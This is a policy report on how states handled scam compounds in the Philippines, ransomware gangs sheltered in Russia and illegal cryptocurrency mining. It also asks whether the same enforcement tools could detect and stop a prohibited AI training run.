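In March 2024 the authorities raided a 20-acre compound in Bamban, a farming town north of Manila. They found more than 700 people there, including Filipinos, Chinese, Vietnamese and Rwandans. Zun Yuan Technology ran the operation on land owned by Baofu Land Development. Documents at the site allegedly named the town's mayor, Alice Guo, as Baofu's president, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines*.

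Senators questioned Guo that May. She had run for office as a Filipino, but her fingerprints matched those of a Chinese national named Guo Hua Ping, and a Manila court later declared her "undoubtedly a Chinese citizen". She lost her post and fled, and Indonesian police caught her in September 2024. Some people accused her of spying for China, but she went to prison on trafficking charges.

On 20 November 2025 a court in Pasig, part of Metro Manila, sentenced Guo and three co-defendants to life imprisonment for organising the trafficking. Four other co-defendants got the same sentence on other charges. The court also fined Guo 2 million pesos and gave the compound to the state. GMA News (2025) valued the compound at 6 billion pesos, about $100 million.

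Bamban looks like the simplest form of capture, since Mayor Guo had a stake in the land under the compound. But her influence was mostly local. National agencies raided the site, the Senate questioned her in public, and an ordinary criminal court convicted her twenty months after the raid. In Cambodia, by contrast, tycoons accused of protecting compounds have kept their Senate seats.

### The ban

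On 25 June 2024, Finance Secretary Ralph Recto gave President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. a study recommending a ban on offshore gaming operators (POGOs), according to the Department of Finance's *Recto lauds PBBM's decision to ban POGOs*. Four weeks later, in his annual address to Congress, Marcos accused the industry of fraud, trafficking, torture and murder. "Effective today, all POGOs are banned," he said, to loud cheers, according to the official transcript, RTVM's *State of the Nation Address* (2024). He gave the gaming regulator, PAGCOR, until the end of the year to wind down the POGOs and told the labour department to find other jobs for their Filipino workers.

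Malacañan Palace's *Executive Order No. 74* (2024), which Marcos signed on 5 November, barred PAGCOR from issuing or renewing licences and required every operator to stop by 31 December. It also covered licences from special economic zones, which might otherwise have become refuges like the Golden Triangle zone in Laos. It enlisted homeowners' associations to report operators who moved into housing estates and apartment blocks.

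A later president could have cancelled the order. The Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 12312* (2025), which Marcos signed on 23 October 2025, made the ban harder to undo by removing every agency's power to license offshore gaming. A first offence carries six to eight years in prison, and a third carries up to twelve. The law also punishes people who help the business indirectly, such as landlords, those who register front companies, and suppliers of fake birth certificates. Officials who take part get the maximum sentence and lose their jobs and retirement benefits.

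One clause requires whoever seizes POGO equipment to destroy it, which raises the same worry about lost evidence as the crushed computers at KK Park. In April 2026 the Presidential Anti-Organized Crime Commission, which leads enforcement of the ban, adopted procedures for collecting evidence, so the Philippines has at least tried to address this.

### What closed and what went underground

The licensed industry ended, though it was already much smaller than in 2019. PAGCOR's chairman, Alejandro Tengco, counted 48 remaining licensees in early 2024, according to BusinessWorld's *Gaming revenue reaches P285B in 2023; P336B eyed for 2024*. UN Philippines reported that by April 2026 the anti-crime commission had freed 5,949 people, including 3,483 foreigners, and that 218 suspects were awaiting trial. The government had deported thousands of foreign workers by mid-2025, but the commission estimated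 that more than 9,000 others were still at large in the country.

Senator Sherwin Gatchalian, the main author of the law, told the Inquirer in July 2025 that 90 to 95 per cent of the industry's remnants had gone. He said kidnappings among Chinese nationals, once rampant, no longer frightened the neighbours. He thought most of the remaining workers had stayed to avoid prosecution in China, or because they had girlfriends or babies in the Philippines. Gatchalian had campaigned for the ban for years, so his percentage is best treated as an impression.

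Other accounts from 2025 and 2026 are less positive. Focus Gaming News reported in 2025 that more than a hundred operators were still working on a small scale from apartments, hotel rooms and resorts. *PNP vows sustained crackdown on scam hubs* (Villamente, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the national police were concentrating on small networks in Metro Manila, Palawan and Cebu. That October Winston Casio, a former spokesman for the anti-crime commission, said thousands of people connected with the business probably remained in and around the capital. The Chinese Commercial News, a Manila newspaper, reported that most had left the big compounds for apartments, and that some operators now called themselves outsourcing firms, technology companies or lenders.

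Moving into apartments probably makes the operators harder to find. A compound for 700 people needs a large plot and the goodwill of an official such as a mayor, while ten people with phones need only a flat and a landlord who doesn't ask questions. But hundreds of trafficked workers are also harder to hold captive in flats, which would be a real gain even if the fraud continued.

Some of the surviving operations are large. On 2 October 2026, almost two years after the deadline, immigration officers, detectives and soldiers raided two sites in Zamboanga Sibugay, a province in the far south. *Philippines Arrests 244 Foreigners in Largest POGO Raid of 2026* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that they arrested 244 foreigners, an average of about 120 per site and the most in any such raid that year, and found some 3,000 phones. Casio blames corruption and thinks investigators should look into local officials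 wherever such a hub is found.

### What moved abroad

In September 2023, before the ban, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said that Philippine raids had already pushed some operators into other countries, according to Scoop's *ASEAN, China, And UNODC Agree To A Plan Of Action*. After the ban, operations seem to have moved to Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, the Inquirer reported. The immigration bureau warned that traffickers were taking a growing number of Filipinos abroad by unofficial routes to work for similar companies.

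Deportation could have made this worse. Hontiveros had heard reports of improper procedures and asked the bureau to make sure workers went home rather than to Cambodia or Myanmar, where they could start again. The 2025 law now requires the bureau to send deported workers directly to their country of birth or citizenship.

Sri Lanka is a newer destination. Recruiters there have used TikTok, Facebook and Telegram to look for former POGO workers, according to Counterpoint's *Lanka emerges as new hub for offshore online gaming operations*. The Lowy Institute's *Asia's scam centre problem is moving on, not shutting down* (2026) found that scam-related arrests reported in Sri Lanka in the first three months of 2026 exceeded half the total for 2025. Cambodia's crackdown was also driving people out by then, so the Philippine ban explains only part of the rise. Nobody knows how much of the fraud moved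 abroad rather than stopping, and POGO managers who resettled in Cambodia in 2025 may have since moved again.

### What it cost

The ban cost the state roughly 14 billion pesos ($250 million) a year in taxes and fees, if its 2022 tax receipts and the higher figure for its 2023 fees are a fair guide. The whole industry contributed less than 0.5% of GDP in 2022, according to the economic planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan (Desiderio and Romero, 2024, *Benefits of POGO ban outweigh costs, NEDA says*).

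Estimates of the jobs lost vary widely. Tengco, who was arguing against a shutdown, said close to 70,000 Filipinos worked for the licensees. PIDS, a state think tank, cited 16,700 for 2022. The industry rented 625,000 square metres of space, and office and housing rents fell when it left. Gatchalian welcomed the lower rents, because POGO workers could pay triple what local people could afford.

The finance department's study estimated the industry's yearly benefits at 166.49 billion pesos and its costs at 265.74 billion. It reported a net cost of 99.52 billion pesos (about $1.7 billion), but the two totals differ by 99.25 billion, so someone probably swapped two digits. The benefits must include much more than the state's own income. The cost estimate is harder to trust, because it puts a price on social harm and lost reputation, and because the department was arguing for a ban. Even so,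 the true costs would have to be 37 per cent below the estimate for the industry to break even.

### Why did the government change its mind?

Chinese pressure is one possible explanation for the ban. Balisacan said that China's objections to POGOs had reduced tourism to the Philippines. But the Philippines kept licensing operators for about five years after China restricted online gambling at home, including under Duterte, who was much friendlier to Beijing than Marcos is. In the speech announcing the ban, Marcos also drew cheers for saying that the disputed waters of the West Philippine Sea belonged to the Philippines. Fear of China may have contributed more to the ban than Chinese pressure did, since the government justified the ban partly on national security grounds and many Filipinos suspected the mayor of Bamban of being a Chinese agent.

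Falling revenue is an even weaker explanation for the ban, because PAGCOR's collections rose by about 70 per cent in 2023. It probably mattered more that the government could manage without the money. Offshore gaming brought in only 4.31 per cent of PAGCOR's gaming income that year, while electronic games, which the ban did not cover, brought in almost seven times as much.

Domestic politics is the explanation that best fits the timing. Tengco was still defending the industry in early 2024. The Bamban raid came in March, the Senate questioned Guo in May, and Marcos banned the operators in July, when his alliance with the Duterte family was falling apart. The ban was popular, and it embarrassed a rival because the industry had grown under Duterte. The change of policy was still real, and it suggests that public hearings and a competitive political system can turn a government against a haven.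 That is of little help in Cambodia, where the government shut down the news outlet that had reported most on the compounds.

Foreign financial pressure also played some part. The Philippines was on the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The executive order cited money laundering and damage to the country's reputation. Gatchalian credits the crackdown with helping to get the country off the list, though its removal also required wider financial reforms.

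### After the will to act

The Philippines had much the same police, courts and territory in 2025 as in 2023. The main change was that the national government stopped selling licences to offshore gaming operators and began prosecuting them, and the big compounds mostly disappeared. This is about the best real-world evidence of how much a haven depends on the host government's choice. The evidence is imperfect because raids had begun before the ban and nobody had published a reliable count of the compounds. The Philippines was also an easy case. By USIP's estimate, scams are a far larger part of Cambodia's economy than offshore gaming was of the Philippines', so a Cambodian prime minister who did the same would give up far more money and take it from his own party's backers.

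The remaining problems are partly due to a lack of skill among police. After one raid in Metro Manila, police had 36 hours to file charges. "How do you prove a cybercrime in 36 hours?" the anti-crime commission's former operations director asked, according to UN Philippines. His officers charged the suspects with human trafficking instead, which is easier to prove when a building is full of captive foreigners but would be much harder to prove against a few willing fraudsters in a flat.

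UNODC helped the commission write its new procedures, which also cover witness statements, custody of suspects and the recovery of assets. In December 2025, with European Union funding, UNODC brought police and immigration officers from across Southeast Asia to learn from the commission's experience. Outside help became more useful once the government had decided to act, because before 2024 foreign trainers would have been teaching investigators whose own government licensed the industry.

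Even then, parts of the government did not always pursue the same goal. In January 2026 the Philippines began letting Chinese visitors in for 14 days without a visa. By October the president's office had asked the foreign ministry to find out whether illegal operators were using the scheme to bring in staff (Tupikova, 2026, *Philippines to Review Chinese Visa-Free Entry Over POGO Concerns*).

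## What can be done to criminals whose host state will not arrest them?

The Philippines could raid its offshore gaming sites because they were on territory its own police controlled. American and European police cannot raid ransomware groups in Russia, so they go after the parts of the business outside Russia, such as rented servers, foreign accounts and members who take holidays abroad.

### How the tools work

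A ransomware gang needs servers for its leak site, its payment pages and the control panels its affiliates use. It often rents them in countries where police can get a court order. Police usually copy a server's contents before shutting it down, so a seizure gives investigators a record of the gang's members and customers as well as interrupting its work. The interruption may be short. Hakmeh and colleagues found that groups quickly move to new hosting firms, register new web addresses and find other ways to collect money. Police sometimes break into servers abroad without the local government's consent, and the law on that is unsettled.

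Police can publish what they find on a gang's seized server to undermine the trust that its members and victims place in it. Most members know each other only by usernames, and an affiliate relies on the developers to protect his identity and pay him his share. Victims have to believe that the gang will unlock their files and delete the stolen copies.

An indictment publishes the suspect's name and some of the evidence even when no trial follows, and the suspect can no longer safely visit a country that might extradite him. A reward gives his associates a reason to reveal who he is or when he plans to travel. Naming a suspect can also disrupt his business. In January 2026 Interpol put the operator of the ransomware group Devman on its wanted list, and by early February all of the group's leak sites were offline, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). The timing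 suggests a connection, though the group may have had other problems.

Unlike Chen Zhi, a Russian hacker often has little property that Western sanctions can freeze. But sanctions also affect his victims, because an American company may break the law by paying a ransom to someone on the sanctions list. Sanctions on hosting firms can affect many gangs at once. In February 2025, for example, Western governments sanctioned Zservers, which had hosted LockBit and other ransomware groups.

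Hakmeh and colleagues want governments to concentrate on such suppliers and to prepare sanctions packages in advance, because the European Union needs unanimity and often moves slowly. They also want governments to distinguish countries that shelter these firms deliberately from those that cannot stop them.

### The LockBit takedown

LockBit was behind 25 per cent of ransomware attacks in the year before police moved against it, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. On 19 February 2024 the agency and its partners took over LockBit's leak site. The next day they replaced the stolen data there with material about LockBit, as described in the World Economic Forum's *LockBit* (2024). Visitors could now find keys for unlocking victims' files and read that police had arrested two people. The site also advertised a reward of $10 million for information about the gang's alleged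 leader, who used the name "LockBitSupp".

In addition to the website, the police took down 34 servers, according to a Europol account relayed in *Updating*, a post on the blog DataBreaches.Net (Dissent, 2024). Infosecurity Magazine (2024) reported that they seized the infrastructure behind StealBit, LockBit's own tool for copying victims' files, and held more than 1,000 decryption keys. They also froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts. The two arrests were in Poland and Ukraine, and American prosecutors charged two more suspects, both Russian.

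According to NetSec.news' *LockBit Ransomware Operation Disrupted by Law Enforcement; Decryptor Released*, affiliates who logged in found a message from the police saying that investigators had their chats and knew whom they had attacked and how much they had stolen. "You can thank LockBitSupp and their flawed infrastructure for this situation," it added. Victims also had reason to lose trust in LockBit, because the seized servers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, still held data from companies that had paid the group to delete it.

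In May 2024 American prosecutors identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev. Two years later Check Point still described LockBitSupp as an active operator, so naming him had not stopped him from operating.

LockBit had a new leak site within days, but according to Hakmeh and colleagues, its activity dropped sharply and affiliates stopped trusting it. Cisco Talos, a security research group, ranked LockBit first among ransomware groups in its 2024 report and 35th a year later.

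In March 2026 Hakmeh and colleagues wrote that LockBit had shown little meaningful recovery, but that judgement soon looked out of date. LockBit had launched a new version of its software in September 2025, and Check Point counted 163 victims on LockBit's leak site in the first quarter of 2026. This was twice as many as in the previous quarter and the fourth-highest count of any gang. More than half of those names appeared in January, and some may be old or invented, because the gangs write these lists themselves.

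The revival has since faded. LockBit posted 26 victims one week in June and 33 the next, but four to ten a week from early August, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). In the week to 9 September it made 6 of the 173 claims listed in eCrime.ch's *Weekly Ransomware & Data Leak Intelligence* (2026), or about 3.5 per cent. Its share before the takedown was 20 to 30 per cent.

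### Operation Endgame

Cronos targeted a single gang, but Operation Endgame, which began three months later, targets the malware that criminals use to get into networks. One common type, a *loader*, infects a computer through something like a fake browser update and then installs whatever the criminal renting it wants. Another, a *stealer*, collects passwords. Criminals rent out these programs much as LockBit rented out its ransomware, and many gangs use the same few products, so shutting one down should hurt several gangs at once.

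| Round | Main targets | Servers taken down | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets (networks of infected computers) | More than 100 | Four arrests; over 2,000 domains seized |
| May 2025 | New malware and successors to earlier targets | About 300 | 20 arrest warrants; 650 domains; €3.5 million in cryptocurrency |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | Arrest of VenomRAT's main suspect in Greece |
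| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 domains; €41 million in cryptocurrency restricted |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC again | 235 | 218 domains; over 6 million stolen logins found |

The figures for the first round come from Fortune (2024), and those for the next three come from Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. For the latest round, the server and login figures come from Zorz (2026), *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, and the domain figures come from a Dutch police statement, Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

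Each round can help the next. In 2024 police seized a database of people who had bought access to infected computers through a botnet called Smokeloader. They later used it to track down customers, and detained or questioned five of them. The June 2026 round also reached Evil Corp, a gang with unusually good protection in Moscow. Without entering Russia, police cleaned 14,971 infected websites that were spreading SocGholish, malware they link to the gang.

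But some of the targets came back. Police took down DanaBot, another malware service, in May 2025, and six months later it had new servers and cryptocurrency wallets, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reported that StealC needed a second takedown five months after the first.

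The average price of access to a company network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the firm Darkweb IQ in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The price should have risen if Endgame were making access scarce. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation and a glut of stolen passwords. The price might have fallen even further without the takedowns, and full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium, but criminals can evidently still find cheap access.

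### Arrests abroad

The three Russians extradited to the United States between June and September 2026 were sent from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand, according to The Moscow Times. Prosecutors allege that the most recent, Searzhudin Aktulayev, and his partners used about 255 fake accounts on a freelancing website to send malicious files to some 80,000 people in 2016 and 2017. Cyprus detained him in May 2025 and handed him over fifteen months later. He first appeared in an American court about nine years after the alleged crimes.

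Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh who allegedly belonged to a team that carried out attacks with the INC and Lynx ransomware and demanded more than $500 million in ransoms. The U.S. Department of Justice did not say how much the victims paid. Khlynovskiy faces up to 27 years in prison (Greig, 2026, *Kazakh ransomware hacking suspect extradited from Italy*).

In July 2026 Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and computer fraud over Ryuk ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020. Muncaster (2026), in *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge*, reports that Vardanyan and his partners allegedly received about 1,610 bitcoin, then worth over $15 million.

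Prosecutors do not describe any of these three men as the leader of a major gang, and a gang can replace an affiliate. The threat of arrest probably affects more people than arrests do, but nobody can count the hackers who cancelled a trip to Thailand or chose a legal job because of it.

Even convicted criminals may be sent home early. The two hackers Russia got back in August 2024, in a large prisoner exchange that freed the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, were Roman Seleznev, who was serving 27 years for stealing payment card data, and Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded shares using stolen company reports. The money launderer Alexander Vinnik went home around the time Russia released Marc Fogel, an American teacher. Many people would think it right to release these criminals to free Gershkovich and Fogel, but a well-connected Russian hacker can now hope to serve only part of his sentence,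 and Russia has a reason to jail more foreigners.

### Have payments fallen?

| Year | Ransoms paid | Attacks or claimed victims | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 4,400 | 72% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 4,634 | About 63% |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | Nearly 8,000 | 28% |

The payment estimates and shares come from Chainalysis. The attack counts come from Freed (2025), *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024*, for the first two years and from Poddar (2026), *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, for 2025. The earlier payment rates come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

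Chainalysis collects cryptocurrency addresses from ransom notes, criminal websites and firms that help victims, according to SANS, a security training organisation, and adds up the payments to them. It misses any address that nobody has reported, so its totals grow as more information arrives. Its first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. Measured by first estimates, payments rose by 1 per cent in 2025 instead of falling by 8 per cent. TRM Labs, another cryptocurrency-tracing firm, also found payments roughly steady, at around $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). The only clear drop was in 2024, when payments fell by 29 per cent from the year before.

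The victim counts are less reliable. Most come from leak sites, where gangs sometimes repost old victims or copy names from each other. A company that pays quickly may never appear there. The table also exaggerates the rise in 2025 because it combines different counts. Poddar reports a 50 per cent increase, which implies more than 5,000 victims in 2024, not 4,634.

The payment rates are even harder to interpret. The share of victims who paid probably did not really fall from about 63 to 28 per cent in a year. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, recorded a much smaller decline, from 28 per cent in early 2024 to 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025). A 2026 survey by the security company Sophos found no real decline. Among victims whose data the attackers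 had encrypted, 48 per cent paid, close to the average for the past four years. That figure leaves out attacks that only stole data, where victims may have less reason to pay.

Ransoms are also a poor measure of harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times the ransoms Chainalysis has traced for the whole year.

### Takedowns or better backups?

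The number of attacks rose while payments fell. This suggests that changes among victims mattered more than police operations, which should have reduced attacks too if they were the main cause. A company with good backups can restore its own files and refuse to pay. Arete, a firm that responds to such attacks, told Chainalysis that fewer victims were paying because of better backups and software that detects intruders early. In Coveware's data, payment rates declined over six years, starting well before Cronos.

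The timing of the drop in 2024 is better evidence that the takedowns reduced payments. Freed reports that payments fell from $492 million in the first half of the year to $321 million in the second. Cronos and the first round of Endgame had just taken place, and companies are unlikely to have improved their backups enough in six months to explain the drop. Still, a few very large ransoms can distort a half-year total. Analysts at Google Cloud think both disruptions and better security may have reduced profits, but don't say how much each contributed.

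The two causes also overlap. When police revealed that LockBit had kept data it was paid to delete, other victims had less reason to pay. Breaking up the large gangs may have had a similar effect. Check Point counted 51 active groups in early 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025, and many of the new ones had no reputation to protect. One of them, Obscura, used software so faulty that victims could never recover files larger than a gigabyte, even if they paid. Such faults reduce the gangs' income, but they harm victims without backups even more. By early 2026 the number of groups had dropped to 71, and the ten largest accounted for 71 per cent of victims, so the effect of the break-ups may be fading.

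Some of the harm may have moved to other countries. Americans used to make up more than half of LockBit's victims, but only about 21 per cent in early 2026. Check Point suspects that LockBit is avoiding countries that pursue it, though the gang may instead have recruited affiliates with access to networks elsewhere. Across all gangs, about half the victims were still American.

Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that police have won tactical successes without doing lasting damage to the wider criminal business, and the number of attacks and the falling price of access support this. They also found no public evidence that Russia relies less on hackers outside the government. But they understate the damage to LockBit, which lost most of its market share and has not regained it. The takedowns probably also contributed to the drop in payments in 2024, though they haven't made ransomware rare.

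### Would the same tools stop a training run?

As with Prince Group's property, these governments mostly acted on their own territory or with another state's consent, so they could use the same tools whether the host was unwilling or unable to act. But the tools are suited to a business that repeats the same crime. A takedown that comes too late for one hospital can still protect the next, and investigators learn from each attack. If one prohibited training run produced a dangerous AI model, arresting the developers years later would not eliminate the model, and even a raid the following week might miss a copy.

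A ransomware gang has to advertise for affiliates and persuade strangers to pay it. A covert AI developer may have no customers, so exposure would damage it less. Exposure could still frighten off investors, staff and chip suppliers, but only if it came before the training run finished.

The threat of arrest abroad might work better on AI researchers than on hackers. Skilled engineers can find well-paid legal work in many countries, so they would lose a lot if an indictment confined them to one. But the threat would deter them only if they believed it before they took the job, and it would have little effect on someone who never planned to leave the country.

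A group that succeeded on its first training run and kept the model to itself would be the hardest for police to catch, because it would give them very few chances to find it. Developers usually train smaller models first and make mistakes along the way, and a group that wanted to make money would have to sell access to its model or use it in repeated crimes. Each of these would give investigators another chance to find the group.

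## What does illegal cryptocurrency mining show about hidden computing?

Stopping a prohibited training run requires finding the computers first. Governments have little experience looking for secret AI clusters, but several have spent years looking for cryptocurrency mines, which are rooms or warehouses full of machines that earn digital money. These mines are the closest large example of computing that owners hide from a state.

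A bitcoin mining machine guesses numbers, looking for one that meets certain conditions. The first machine to find one earns new bitcoin for its owner, and a new round starts about every ten minutes. A guess is worth the same wherever the machine is, so profit depends largely on the price of electricity. An economist in Kosovo's capital told the magazine Prishtina Insight that a computer with five graphics cards could use up to €150 of electricity in a month and earn up to €300. With free electricity, the profit would double. Miners therefore look for places where electricity is subsidised or easy to steal, and where nobody enforces the rules.

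### China after the ban

In early 2020 China had 69.3 per cent of the world's bitcoin mining, according to University of Cambridge estimates that Fortune (2021) reported. The Chinese government banned mining in June 2021. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's share drops to zero in July and August, then jumps to 22.29 per cent in September. In January 2022 it was still 21.11 per cent, second only to the United States.

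The Cambridge researchers doubt that Chinese mining really fell to zero after the ban, as their data showed. The data comes from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. Pools record where each miner's internet connection seems to come from, but miners can disguise this. Hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining would have been hard to build in one month, so many Chinese miners had probably worked through the summer while appearing to be abroad. The method was least reliable just after the ban, when an inspector would have needed it most. The same data also placed 3.06 per cent of mining in Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mines.

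The ban did drive many miners out. The world's mining power fell to 57 billion billion guesses a second in late June, then climbed back to 194 billion billion by late December as miners set up elsewhere. Between April and August, Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent, according to Rauchs, who led the Cambridge centre's work on digital assets. Kazakhstan then had power cuts, raised taxes on miners and began pursuing unregistered ones.

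The Cambridge shares imply that mining inside China also grew again, from 30 billion billion guesses a second in September 2021 to about 40 billion billion in January 2022. Few governments have more control over their power grid and internet than China's. The figures can't show whether the remaining miners had hidden well or local officials had left them alone.

### Iran

Iran licenses some cryptocurrency mines, but according to Fortune, 85 per cent of the country's mining in 2021 was unlicensed. The government had enlisted spies to find machines, which people hid in places including homes and mosques. Mining in a mosque is cheap because Iran's mosques, schools and hospitals receive free electricity (Naharnet, 2024).

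Officials disagree about the scale of illegal mining in Iran. The state power company, Tavanir, had seized more than 240,000 machines by February 2025, and an estimated three times as many were still running, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). The head of Tehran's electricity distributor gave a lower figure of 427,000 active machines using more than 1,400 megawatts, the Iranian news agency WANA reported.

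Tavanir's highest estimate of illegal mining comes from an internet outage in 2025. National power consumption dropped by 2,400 megawatts during the outage, and Tavanir concluded that more than 900,000 illegal machines had stopped, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). The reasoning is partly sound, because a mine cannot earn anything offline. But the outage came during the conflict with Israel, when other businesses may also have shut, so the estimate is probably too high.

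Some of the miners may have had armed protection. Middle East Forum's *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State* describes the energy ministry's attempt to close an illegal mine in 2021. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force with large business interests, allegedly resisted with weapons, and the intelligence ministry did not answer a request for help. The article adds that parliament passed a law in 2022 allowing military institutions to have private power connections. The Forum is an American advocacy group that opposes Iran's government, and its account of the armed standoff lacks independent confirmation. In June 2026 the United States accused Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange of processing money for the Guards, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). That accusation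 supports the claim that the Guards use cryptocurrency, but not that they mine it.

If the Forum is right, this is capture by an armed branch of the state. One ministry offers rewards for tips about illegal mines while soldiers guard some of them. On 2 December 2026 Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill against unauthorised use of power for mining, the Russian news agency Prime reported. Offenders would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the cost of the energy, and repeat offenders could go to prison. The bill might not affect a military mine that has its own lawful power connection.

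### Malaysia

Malaysia's government appears willing to act and has a capable national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB). Between 2020 and August 2025, TNB found 13,827 premises that had illegally used power for mining, which cost it 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), according to Nationwide News' *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft*. The average loss was about $80,000 per site.

TNB monitors smart meters and keeps an internal database of suspects, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). Smart meters help expose theft because a utility can compare the power it sends to a street with the amount its customers' meters record. Investigators also fly drones to look for unusual heat and carry handheld sensors that detect abnormal power use, according to Ngo's *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen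 electricity* (2025). Some cases begin when neighbours complain about strange birdsong, which miners play from recordings to cover the noise of their machines.

The thefts have continued. In May 2026 a deputy minister put the loss at 700 million ringgit a year, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026). The earlier total averages about 810 million a year, so the improvement is small even if the two figures are comparable. Ford reports that anti-corruption officers join the police on raids, so the government may suspect that officials help some miners. But concealment and cheap equipment could explain much of the problem without corruption, since a miner who loses a few machines can start again in another rented house.

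### Abkhazia and northern Kosovo

Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the 1990s and depends on Russia. Its government legalised mining and then struggled to reverse the decision. The territory runs short of electricity each winter, and JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* attributes half the shortfall to mining. But data from the local utility is inconclusive about how much of it mining causes, according to Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025).

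The Abkhaz police can find even a single mining machine. They confiscated one from a balcony in the capital, Sukhumi, and showed its owner's home on television. Larger farms have been harder to punish. Criminal charges apply only above a certain level of power use, and the interior minister said every farm of that size turned out to have several owners, each with a share below the limit. "We don't catch or prosecute murderers, so what can be said about miners?" the head of customs told JAMnews. He thought no law would work without the will to enforce it.

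In December 2024 one Abkhaz legislator shot another dead while parliament was considering a mining ban. Witnesses told JAMnews that the two had argued over the ban, though *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side* (Benson, 2024) reported at the time that the motive was unclear.

The Abkhaz energy minister says that annual electricity consumption fell from almost 3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2022, when mining peaked, to almost 2.1 billion in 2025, and credits the campaign against illegal use. Seizures alone can explain only a small part of the drop. The authorities identified 2,059 machines in 2024, according to Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining*. If each drew about 3.3 kilowatts all year, together they would have used about 60 million kilowatt-hours, a fifteenth of the drop. Other miners may have switched off or left, but long blackouts also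 reduce consumption.

The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that Serbs in northern Kosovo do not recognise the government in Pristina and had not paid for electricity since the war of 1998–99. The electricity they used cost around €12 million a year. Residents rented out attics, garages and whole houses to miners, according to Prishtina Insight (2022). In RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times*, one miner claimed to earn up to €2,000 a month, about five times the average income.

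Kosovo banned mining in January 2022. Its authority in the north is disputed, but its police could still work there, and they seized 194 machines in two raids within three days, bne IntelliNews reported. The government has since brought in electricity bills for residents there, according to Tizard's *End Of Free Electricity For Cryptocurrency Miners In Northern Kosovo*. This may matter more than the raids, because if residents have to pay for electricity, mining becomes less profitable whether or not the police find the machines.

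### Prince Group's mines

American prosecutors allege that Cambodia's Prince Group, which rejects their accusations, also mined bitcoin on an industrial scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), the court filing that seeks ownership of the seized bitcoin, describes two mining businesses. Warp Data ran mines in Laos and had a subsidiary in Texas. Lubian was based in China, had mines across Asia, including in Iran, and was for a time the world's sixth-largest bitcoin mining operation.

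Criminals can launder money through mining by spending the proceeds of fraud on machines and electricity, then using the machines to produce new coins with no criminal history. Chen Zhi, Prince's founder, allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost." Prosecutors say Lubian also mixed new coins with other money. New coins make up more than 80 to 90 per cent of the funds received at most mining operations, but they made up only 30 per cent at Lubian.

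Lubian did not hide its machines the way the Malaysian miners did. One of its addresses carried the name "Lubian.com" in bitcoin's public ledger. It allegedly hid where its money came from, and the FBI traced the source through payments rather than power use. Prosecutors do not link any of Chen's alleged bribes to a particular mine.

If the allegations are true, a criminal group based in a haven could finance and run large computing sites in several countries, including the United States. Between November 2022 and March 2023, one shell company sent Warp Data more than $60 million, enough to buy about 1,900 H100s at MIRI's price. But running mining machines takes much less skill than training an AI model, so Prince's mines are no evidence that it could have trained one.

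### How far does the comparison with AI training hold?

Bitcoin machines could not train a large AI model, because most contain chips that can do only one kind of calculation. They are also much easier to scatter than AI chips. A mining machine on a balcony receives a short message, makes its guesses and sends back a short answer. If the police take it, the other machines keep working. A slow connection costs the miner some income, because another miner's answer may reach the network first, but it does not stop the work.

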